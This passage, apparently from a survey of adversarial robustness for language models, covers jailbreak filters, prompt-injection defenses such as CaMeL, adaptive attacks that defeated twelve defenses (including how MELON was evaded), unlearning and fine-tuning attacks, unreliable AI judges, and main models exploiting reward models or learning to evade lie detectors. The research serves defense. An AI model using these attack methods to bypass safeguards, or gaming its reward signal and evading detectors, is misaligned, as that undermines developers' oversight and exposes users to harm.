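where a is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores of neighboring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't set off an alarm. For a medium-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

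The table gives their results for each design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost of the filters (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
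| One filter that reads question and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, better filter second | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, better filter second | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to measure, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had eight in nearly a million attempts, less than half the older rate. This is better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps, although the bounties and questions changed between tests.

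Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version. But with substantial effort and automated tools, specialists outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe. So even many failed attempts by bounty hunters are weak evidence about what a specialist can do.

A filter is a learned classifier, and attackers can fool it much as they fool image classifiers. But jailbreaking is harder in one respect, because the attacker needs a long, accurate answer that also gets past every filter, rather than just a wrong label. The drop in Opus 4's score shows that getting an accurate answer and evading the filters can conflict, which may be why layers that can each be broken still add so much work for attackers.

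### Limiting what a successful attack can do

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a design for AI agents that assumes an attacker will sometimes fool the model. CaMeL separates the user's request from text written by strangers. An ordinary agent is vulnerable to prompt injection because the same model reads both, and either can determine what the model does next.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes its parts. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes the steps of the task as a short program. A quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted material, such as emails, but can't send instructions to the planner. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the plan and operates the tools. It labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against written rules before each action.

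Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requests in his latest email. An attacker has hidden instructions in that email to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planner, which never sees the email, writes four steps: fetch Bob's latest email, extract the name of the document, find the document, and send it to Bob's address in the contact list. The interpreter fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which only returns a name. The hidden instructions can't add a step that forwards the inbox.

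It can still make the quarantined model return the wrong name, perhaps that of the company's salary list. The rules have to catch this. One possible rule for sending a document d to a recipient r is

$$\text{allow if}\quad r \in \text{Readers}(d)\ \text{ and }\ \text{Source}(r)\ \text{is trusted}$$

Bob does not have permission to read the salary list, so the interpreter blocks the message. If the attacker had picked another document that Bob may read, the rule would have allowed the message and Bob would have received the wrong file, which is a much smaller loss than the inbox.

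Restricting which tools an agent may use would, on its own, protect less than CaMeL does. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an agent with permission to send email can leak secrets in a plausible-looking email. CaMeL also checks where the email's contents came from.

The second half of the rule also blocks legitimate actions. If the user had asked the agent to reply to whatever address Bob gave in the email, the interpreter would have blocked the message because the address came from an untrusted source, even though it was genuine. Such blocks reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections. With its rules switched on, CaMeL completed 7 of the 21 tasks that involve the workplace chat program Slack. A similar design, TypeGuard, completed 15 without its rules and 8 with them.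 Slack is only one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, so these figures do not show the overall reduction in completed tasks.

For some tasks, no rule about sources could help. In one, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file. The agent must trust the file to obey the user, so it ends up paying the attacker.

Later designs try to reduce overhead or make the rules easier to set up. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) checks how information flows through the code the agent writes, instead of using separate planning and quarantined models. The system completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked all but one injection. In that case, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted a review recommending another, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack.

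*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes several more defenses. Progent works out the narrowest permissions the user's request needs and enforces them for the rest of the task. ROPE lets an agent fill in a sensitive detail, such as who receives a payment, only with a value traceable to the user or to a source the user has authorized. ROPE relies on a language model to interpret the request, but fixed code then enforces the limits.

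The guarantees get weaker when an agent has to look at a screen and click. Its planner can't know in advance what the screen will show, so it has to write a plan with many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes attacks that used fake buttons to lead the agent down a dangerous branch that the plan allowed. The attackers could influence which of the planned steps the agent took, though they could not add new ones.

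These designs resemble certified defenses for image classifiers. They rule out certain failures whatever the attacker writes, as long as the software and the rules are correct. But they also limit what the agent can do, and someone has to decide which failures to rule out.

### Can anyone fully solve prompt injection?

In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. The statement appeared in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which described how the company trains an automated attacker to find weaknesses in Atlas's browser agent and then patches them. The agent can view any page and click or type as the user would. OpenAI was still optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly would reduce the real-world risk, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI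 says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*.

Six months later, security researchers' view had not changed much. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organization, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". Models have improved, however. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was more resistant to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6.

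OpenAI's pessimism and CaMeL's guarantees are compatible because they concern different kinds of agents. CaMeL prevents some attacks by restricting how its agent can act on what it reads, and the same restriction would remove most of a browser agent's usefulness. A company that needs an agent for a narrow set of tasks can therefore get much firmer protection than one that sells a general-purpose agent.

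### How much effort does a jailbreak take now?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests many developers' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse of the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. For the later system, they needed over seven hours and had to develop a new method. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested.

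The gain came mostly from companies that had invested in specific protections, such as Anthropic's filters. More capable models were not much harder to attack. In a public competition, capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness across models. Protection also depended on the topic. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's red-teaming, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow class of biological requests. AISI generally found other topics much easier.

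One likely reason is that few people need the most dangerous biological details for harmless purposes, so a filter can block those details without hindering many legitimate users. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders ask about software weaknesses as part of their work.

The 2026 results support this, and attackers also have better tools. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank analysis, reports that AISI jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI jailbroke Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the jailbreak to long agent tasks within days.

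A dispute over Fable 5 showed that the severity of a jailbreak can matter more than its existence. In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had obtained information useful for cyberattacks from the model. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic called the flaw a potential narrow jailbreak rather than a universal one. CNAS recommends that the government judge such reports by how many requests the jailbreak works on, whether it works over long tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could repeat it.

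In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI measured how much it costs to jailbreak a model. Its researchers split known jailbreaks into parts and had a program recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one that worked in every field cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their method would need to spend more than $14,000.

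That figure is an estimate for a low-effort attacker. The security vendor Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those particular attacks, so the two groups may not have faced the same safeguards. Still, the contrast matches the history of image defenses, which often stopped known attacks but failed against an expert who studied the target.

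The newest systems combine filters with stronger training of the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits Eykholt and colleagues' finding that, for images, monitoring worked better around a more robust model. But the figure comes from OpenAI's own tests, so it doesn't show how long a determined expert would need to get past the defenses.

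Anthropic has also made its filters stricter by adding what it calls a "safety margin". With a wide margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5, knowing that the filters would block more harmless requests. Its successor, Fable 5.1, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, and Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but the filters still blocked some harmless work. Adversarial training involved a similar tradeoff, making image classifiers more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

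### Who can test a layered system?

Rando and colleagues object that opaque layers hinder outside research. When a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. The company can change either one without notice, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their filters out of the paper to protect the system, which is reasonable for security but prevents other researchers from fully checking or reusing the work.

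Developers can reduce the problem by giving testers more access. Anthropic told participants in its bounty program how the system was built, and it thanked several outside groups, including AISI, for attacking various versions. But such access depends on the company. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (September 2026) reported that AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers also need effective channels for reporting what they find.

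Outsiders can still measure how hard a whole system is to break, as FAR.AI did, but they have more trouble finding out why an attack failed. Athalye and colleagues could trace each failed image defense to a particular mistake because they had the code and the model. A tester who sees only refusals can tell a customer which product is safer but can't teach other researchers as much about how to build a safer one.

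### Models outside the system

Filters and account limits protect only the models a developer runs itself. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run it without the filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals. The developer can't patch the copies. AISI reports much more limited progress in safeguarding open-weight models.

Open-weight models are also catching up with the best-defended ones. AISI found that, on cyber tasks, the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap holds, even perfect filters around the leading closed models would delay attackers' access to a given cyber capability by only about half a year.

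AISI argues that such a delay is still valuable. It calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the new capability first and prepare for its misuse. In cybersecurity, they could find and fix software vulnerabilities. The delay is less useful where defenses take years to build, as they may against a new biological threat.

Developers of open models can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous information to output. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models removed the targeted abilities and left others intact, but that the protection did not necessarily survive further training.

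## Are defenses for language models repeating the pattern?

The best-protected language models rely on large systems that companies build and keep repairing. Researchers have also published many simpler defenses, such as an extra instruction in the prompt, additional training or a small filter, and often reported that almost no attacks got through. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested twelve of these defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

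The team came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken thirteen image defenses together in 2020. The team thought testing had gotten worse since then, because most developers of language model defenses did not try strong adaptive attacks on them.

### Four ways to search for an attack

Three of the twelve defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds an instruction that a program has optimized against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

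Nasr and colleagues attacked all of the defenses with the same loop. They proposed some text, scored what the defended system did with it, kept the best attempts and used those to make the next proposals. They ran the loop in four ways.

One method was to follow the gradient, as attackers of image classifiers do. This is unreliable for text because a program can't change a word slightly, and the effect of swapping in a different word is hard to predict. The team used this method only against RPO.

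Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, worked against more defenses. An attacking model revised each text over five rounds, and after each try it received the defended system's response and a score. The researchers then updated the attacking model's weights to favor the better attempts.

An evolutionary search needed no training. One language model wrote new variants of the most promising texts, and another rated each variant from 1 to 10 on how close it came to success. The search used up to 800 queries per task.

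The team also held a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the search results for the eight defenses that the team tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections. In most rows, the agent runs Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta SecAlign is instead a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, and its developers reported its 2% figure. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's own template.

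| Defense | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% | 73% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

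The fixed attack's results poorly predicted the adaptive attack's. The fixed attack never got past MELON, but the adaptive search did 89% of the time. PIGuard was the most robust defense, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack the other four defenses. They succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, on 100% against Circuit Breakers and in every case they tried against StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no injections, but Nasr and colleagues got the protected model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defense.

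Attacks on MELON show how much an attacker gains by knowing the defense. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarize what the agent has read. If the agent attempts the same action in both runs, the material it read probably caused that action, so MELON raises an alarm. A search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time against a Llama 3.3 agent, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. Once the attacking model was given a description of MELON, it soon wrote injections that did nothing during a summary, and success rose to 95%.

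### People still find attacks that programs miss

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search on 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search got only one run. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

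Even so, this is a large change from image classifiers, where simple programs find adversarial examples far more reliably than any person could. Developers of image defenses can run AutoAttack to get a reasonable first estimate of robustness, but developers of language model defenses have no equivalent and need skilled people to attack each defense.

The team chose the twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques, so they are not a random sample. It gave its attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much a real attacker would have to spend. It left out CaMeL and similar designs, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because those designs would have made the attacks fail in most of the scenarios. The results therefore apply to defenses that try to make a model notice or ignore an attack. For those, the history of image defenses has largely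 repeated itself, and existing attack ideas were again enough once someone adapted them.

### Did unlearning remove the knowledge or hide it?

Filters don't protect a model whose weights are public, so some researchers try to change the model itself. Machine unlearning trains a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge, so that a jailbreak has nothing to extract.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei et al., 2024) tested RMU, a leading unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activations when a dangerous topic comes up. RMU had lowered one model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After further training on ten examples that contained none of the hazardous knowledge, the model's score rose to 61.6%. Those examples couldn't have taught the model hazardous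 biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

RMU's developers had assumed an attacker who cannot change the weights and had reported that further training could undo the method. The re-test therefore refutes the idea that RMU erases knowledge, but not every claim its developers made.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test for exactly this question. They took facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of different historical events, and used several methods to make a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and asked about the remaining fifth. Learning when one event happened doesn't help anyone guess the date of another, so a correct answer suggests that the model had kept the fact all along. They measured

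$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

on the facts left out of the retraining. A model that had really lost them would still get some right by guessing, so the rate would not fall to zero. But for knowledge that the model had picked up in its original training, it was at least 88% for every method they tested, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact.

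This failure resembles gradient masking. In both cases, developers made something hard to find and then tested with tools that couldn't find it.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Other researchers accept that the knowledge is in the model and try to stop attackers from using fine-tuning to bring it out. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, the best-known safeguard of this kind, and called it the first method to withstand the paper's rigorous tests.

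TAR applies the idea of adversarial training to a model's weights. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimize

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

The first term keeps the released model safe and useful. SimAttack is a short simulated fine-tuning attack, θ′ is the resulting model, and R is a penalty that grows if this model has become harmful. λ sets the weight of the penalty. The simulation has to stop after some number of steps, but a real attacker can keep going.

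Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and a related method, RepNoise. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qi's team overturned the original conclusions by changing details such as the random seed, the training schedule or the attacker's data. An attacker would vary these details anyway, if only by accident.

Zloczower and colleagues then tested what happens when the attacker trains for longer. They applied six newer or related safeguards to four open-weight models and fine-tuned each combination at three training speeds. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful questions and answers. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release.

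Even a safeguard that greatly slowed the attack would fail by that standard, so the size of the change is more informative. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the protected models became almost exactly as harmful as the unprotected one. However, a safeguard called VAA kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable. The 2019 guide to testing image defenses had already included this check.

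*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also covers attacks that need no fine-tuning, such as removing the internal signal a model uses to refuse. The paper tested a newer safeguard, ART, added on top of TAR. The combination resisted both fine-tuning and removal of the refusal signal better than the other defenses did, but this doesn't show whether it would survive an attack designed for it.

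Making a safeguard withstand many more training steps may help little in practice, because thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The paper identifies only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning beforehand. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test for such safeguards, with nine kinds of attack on 21 models, which may make future claims easier to compare.

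### Why the problems have become harder

Rando and colleagues argued in early 2025 that researchers in adversarial machine learning had moved from problems they couldn't solve to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their paper appeared again at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) under a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

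A successful attack is harder to define for a language model than for a classifier, because people disagree about which answers are harmful, while a wrong label is clearly wrong. Some prompts produce harmful text without being attacks. If a user types out dangerous instructions and asks the model to repeat them, the user learns nothing new. Unlearning has a similar problem, since someone has to decide which knowledge counts as dangerous biology and which is ordinary virology.

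Language models are harder to defend than image models partly because strong attacks on them are harder to automate. Adversarial training worked for images because a program could generate a strong new attack at every training step. The strongest attacks on language models often come from people, who can't write them that fast, so developers train mostly on attacks they already know. Certified defenses for images also need a limit on how much an attacker can change the image, and prompts have no obvious equivalent. Rando and colleagues saw little hope of building principled defenses for language models. CaMeL, published a month later, suggests they were too pessimistic about agents, though its guarantees cover an agent's actions and not whether its answers are harmful.

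Evaluation gets harder for the same reason. Researchers can check an image defense by removing the limits on the attacker, because any attack should then succeed. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* explains that this check doesn't work for language models, because even an unrestricted automated attack may fail against a model with no added defense. In Nasr's tests, the search succeeded only 75% of the time against an undefended GPT-5 Mini.

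### Can an AI judge tell whether an attack worked?

Checking whether an image attack worked takes one comparison of labels. For jailbreaks, someone has to read the answer, and because automated attacks produce thousands of answers, researchers usually give this job to another language model. Rando and colleagues list three faults in these judges. First, they are less accurate than people, and many count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. Second, an attack may fool the judge as well as the model. Third, a defense whose filter resembles the judge will get an excellent score, because it blocks the answers the judge would have flagged.

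In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) identify several sources of noise that can make it impossible to compare attacks and defenses fairly, including small datasets, inconsistent methods and AI judges. If a judge makes more mistakes on some attacks or models than on others, one attack can appear more effective than another, or one model safer, only because of the judge's mistakes.

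*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared AI judges with human readers. People labeled 6,642 answers that four open-weight models had given to harmful requests, which were sent either directly or with one of four attacks. On the same answers, four AI judges did little better on average than a coin flip. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful answer above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance.

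The study measures how well judges do on difficult cases. To save labor, human annotators labeled only the answers that a fifth AI judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that most failed attacks produce, which are easy to recognize, so the judges' accuracy on all answers must be considerably higher.

Difficult cases still matter a great deal, because many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags even one of its answers. Let f be the share of harmless answers that a judge wrongly flags. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless answers is

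$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

A judge that gives a false alarm once in every 1,000 answers, on average, has a 63% chance of giving at least one in 1,000 answers and is almost certain to give one in 10,000. Best-of-N, a popular attack, tries up to 10,000 slight variations of the same request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the judge's false alarms, and the lowest afterward.

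Judges can also miss harm. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that small changes that left answers just as harmful raised the share of harmful answers a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points. A deliberate attack got a judge to call every answer safe. These errors make defenses look better than they are, so readers can't correct published results just by assuming that attacks are weaker than reported.

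Nasr's results are less exposed to this problem. The team checked its successful attacks by hand, and AgentDojo mostly uses software to check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted. Checking whether an agent emailed a stranger is easier than checking whether a recipe for a weapon would work. Reliable results may therefore be easier to get in research on prompt injection than in research on jailbreaks.

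### A forecast about outside testing

Cost is another reason to expect fewer good evaluations. In February 2025 Schwinn's group predicted that defenses for language models would probably not get the kind of re-tests that had shown so many image defenses to be ineffective. Because the models were expensive to run and the attacks inefficient, many researchers would lack the resources or the incentive. Nasr and colleagues published such a re-test eight months later.

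The forecast was wrong about whether it would happen but partly right about who could do it. Most of the team worked at three leading AI laboratories, and its reinforcement learning attack used a closed model without safety training, which outsiders can't easily get. The evolutionary search needed far fewer resources. When it succeeded against a model and defense, it typically took 13 to 110 queries. University researchers also did much of the work on unlearning and fine-tuning, using models of seven or eight billion weights. So the resources required seem to have been less of an obstacle than Schwinn's group feared, at least for small models and simple defenses.

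The group also promised to revisit its arguments after a year or more, and invited critics to join in. No retrospective seems to have appeared yet. The 2026 audit of judges follows up one of the paper's complaints, and ICML accepted both *A Coin Flip for Safety* and a version of Beyer's paper, *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. Reviewers must know about the problem by now, but they also knew about gradient masking and still accepted defenses that relied on it.

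### Are newer models harder to attack?

The strongest evidence against the bleak view is that newer models resist ordinary attacks better, which Rando and colleagues accept as generally true. In Nasr's tests, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and never against GPT-5 Mini, although neither model had an added defense. The search still succeeded against GPT-5 Mini on 75% of the tasks, but its successes took a median of 58 queries instead of 13.

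Added defenses may also help a model that is already fairly robust. The search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting and to 49% with PIGuard. The Spotlighting result is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion that prompting defenses offer no improvement. But the search's results varied a lot from run to run, and its success rate was higher with Protect AI than with no defense. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger search to break GPT-5 Mini as well. They didn't run one, but their contestants succeeded in every scenario on which both they and the search were tested, including those with this model.

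Rando and colleagues reply that progress on typical attacks is different from progress on the worst one. If s(a) is the success rate of an attack a, and 𝒟 is the mix of attacks that people actually try, the two quantities are

$$\text{average case} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[s(a)] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{a}\, s(a)$$

A developer can lower the share of attacks that succeed by blocking common ones, without changing whether a persistent attacker can eventually find one that works. In the contest, 11.1% of submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without the MELON defense and 0.4% succeeded with it. If every submission had the same chance, an attacker would need an average of about nine tries without MELON and 250 with it. Contestants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON across the models.

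These rates depend heavily on who takes part. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it, more likely because of who the contestants were than because the filter did harm. The rates are still useful, because most attackers are not experts and will eventually give up. Finding a jailbreak now takes AISI's testers hours instead of minutes, which is the same kind of progress.

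Defenders of language models also have the advantage that they can check the model's output. A filter can block an answer that contains instructions for a weapon, whatever the prompt looked like. Image researchers couldn't check a classifier's output this way, because the label "guacamole" gives no hint that the picture shows a cat. Some researchers conclude that jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images, since the model only has to avoid certain answers altogether. Rando and colleagues object that an attacker can still split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, as some did against Anthropic's filters.

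## Which alignment proposals depend on solving adversarial robustness?

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini's main advice to alignment researchers was to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, meaning one that nobody can solve without also solving adversarial examples. Carlini said researchers who choose such a problem are going to lose.

We can apply this advice to any proposal by asking whether it needs a learned component to stay correct while something searches for its errors. A plan to train a model that refuses every harmful request, however cleverly the user words it, clearly does. CaMeL mostly avoids this need by limiting what a fooled model can do.

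The search can come from training as well as from a person, because training searches for weights that raise the model's score. If a second learned model gives the score, training can raise it by improving the answers or by finding answers that the second model overrates, even if neither model intends this.

### Models that train or check other models

Many alignment proposals use one model to train or check another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, March 2023) calls the first model the helper and the second the main model. The main model acts in the world, for example by talking to users. If the helper makes errors that the main model can exploit, developers may end up with a misaligned main model that the helper rates highly.

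The researchers subjectively rated five kinds of proposal on the main model's ability to exploit the helper and the strength of its incentive to do so.

| Proposal | How it works | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A helper scores the main model's answers during training | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Helpers assist people in judging work that is hard to check | Medium | High | High |
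| Imitation learning | The main model copies human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | Copies of a model work together, and a new model learns from them | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | A helper tests or inspects the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The usual example of a learned reward model is the one used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model, so training strongly favors answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

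Scalable oversight has the same weakness. In debate, which is one version of it, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it. Such methods are meant to catch answers that would fool a person working alone, but they can't catch an answer that fools both the person and the AI helping them.

Imitation learning puts much less pressure on the main model to exploit anything, since the model is only trained to match a set of examples. The nearest equivalent to exploitation is overfitting those examples, which is fairly harmless. But the model's performance levels off at around human level.

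Amplification is meant to get past that limit. A model that imitates people splits a hard question into parts, gives the parts to copies of itself and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to imitate the group's combined answers. The model has little incentive to exploit its copies' weaknesses, because it does better by avoiding questions that would make them fail. But it is well able to exploit them, because it may know the weaknesses it shares with its copies, and one bad answer could spread to the rest.

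Auditing tools include adversarial testing and methods for inspecting a model's internals. Developers normally don't reward the main model for passing an audit or let it practice against the tool. But if they keep adjusting the training until the audit gives a good result, they are searching for a model that passes, whether or not it is safe.

Developers can also use an auditing tool directly in training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) studied this with a lie detector and found that the model being trained can learn either to be honest or to evade detection. In the one example that the researchers examined closely, the detector responded mostly to whether an answer was true. It also relied somewhat on superficial patterns, so a person could write an adversarial example by hand.

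### How a rising reward can hide falling quality

The best measurements of this problem concern reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when developers optimize too hard against one. They needed to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, and human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion weights, in place of human judgment. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized against a small model and measured how the large model's score changed.

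The simplest way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model rates highest. A larger n can only raise the small model's average score for the chosen answer. The large model's score, which represents true quality, rose at first and then fell. It followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where R is the gain in true quality over an ordinary answer, and d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the model usually writes. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

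| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in true quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With these values, the answer with the highest reward model score out of 24 million is no better than one picked at random. A developer who looked only at that score would have seen steady improvement throughout.

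Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar formula, with log d in place of the second d.

This fall in quality suggests that the reward model badly overrates certain kinds of answer, and that harder optimization finds them. Simple random error would only slow the gains. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing the highest score then favors answers with high noise as well as high quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score, but it keeps rising. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of each gain in the score is a gain in quality.

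Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but in these experiments the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. They also compared main models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights, and quality peaked at almost the same distance from the original model for both. This is mild evidence against the fear that more capable models will exploit their reward models faster, but it comes from only two models, both small by current standards.

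Some newer methods train the main model directly on people's comparisons, but removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

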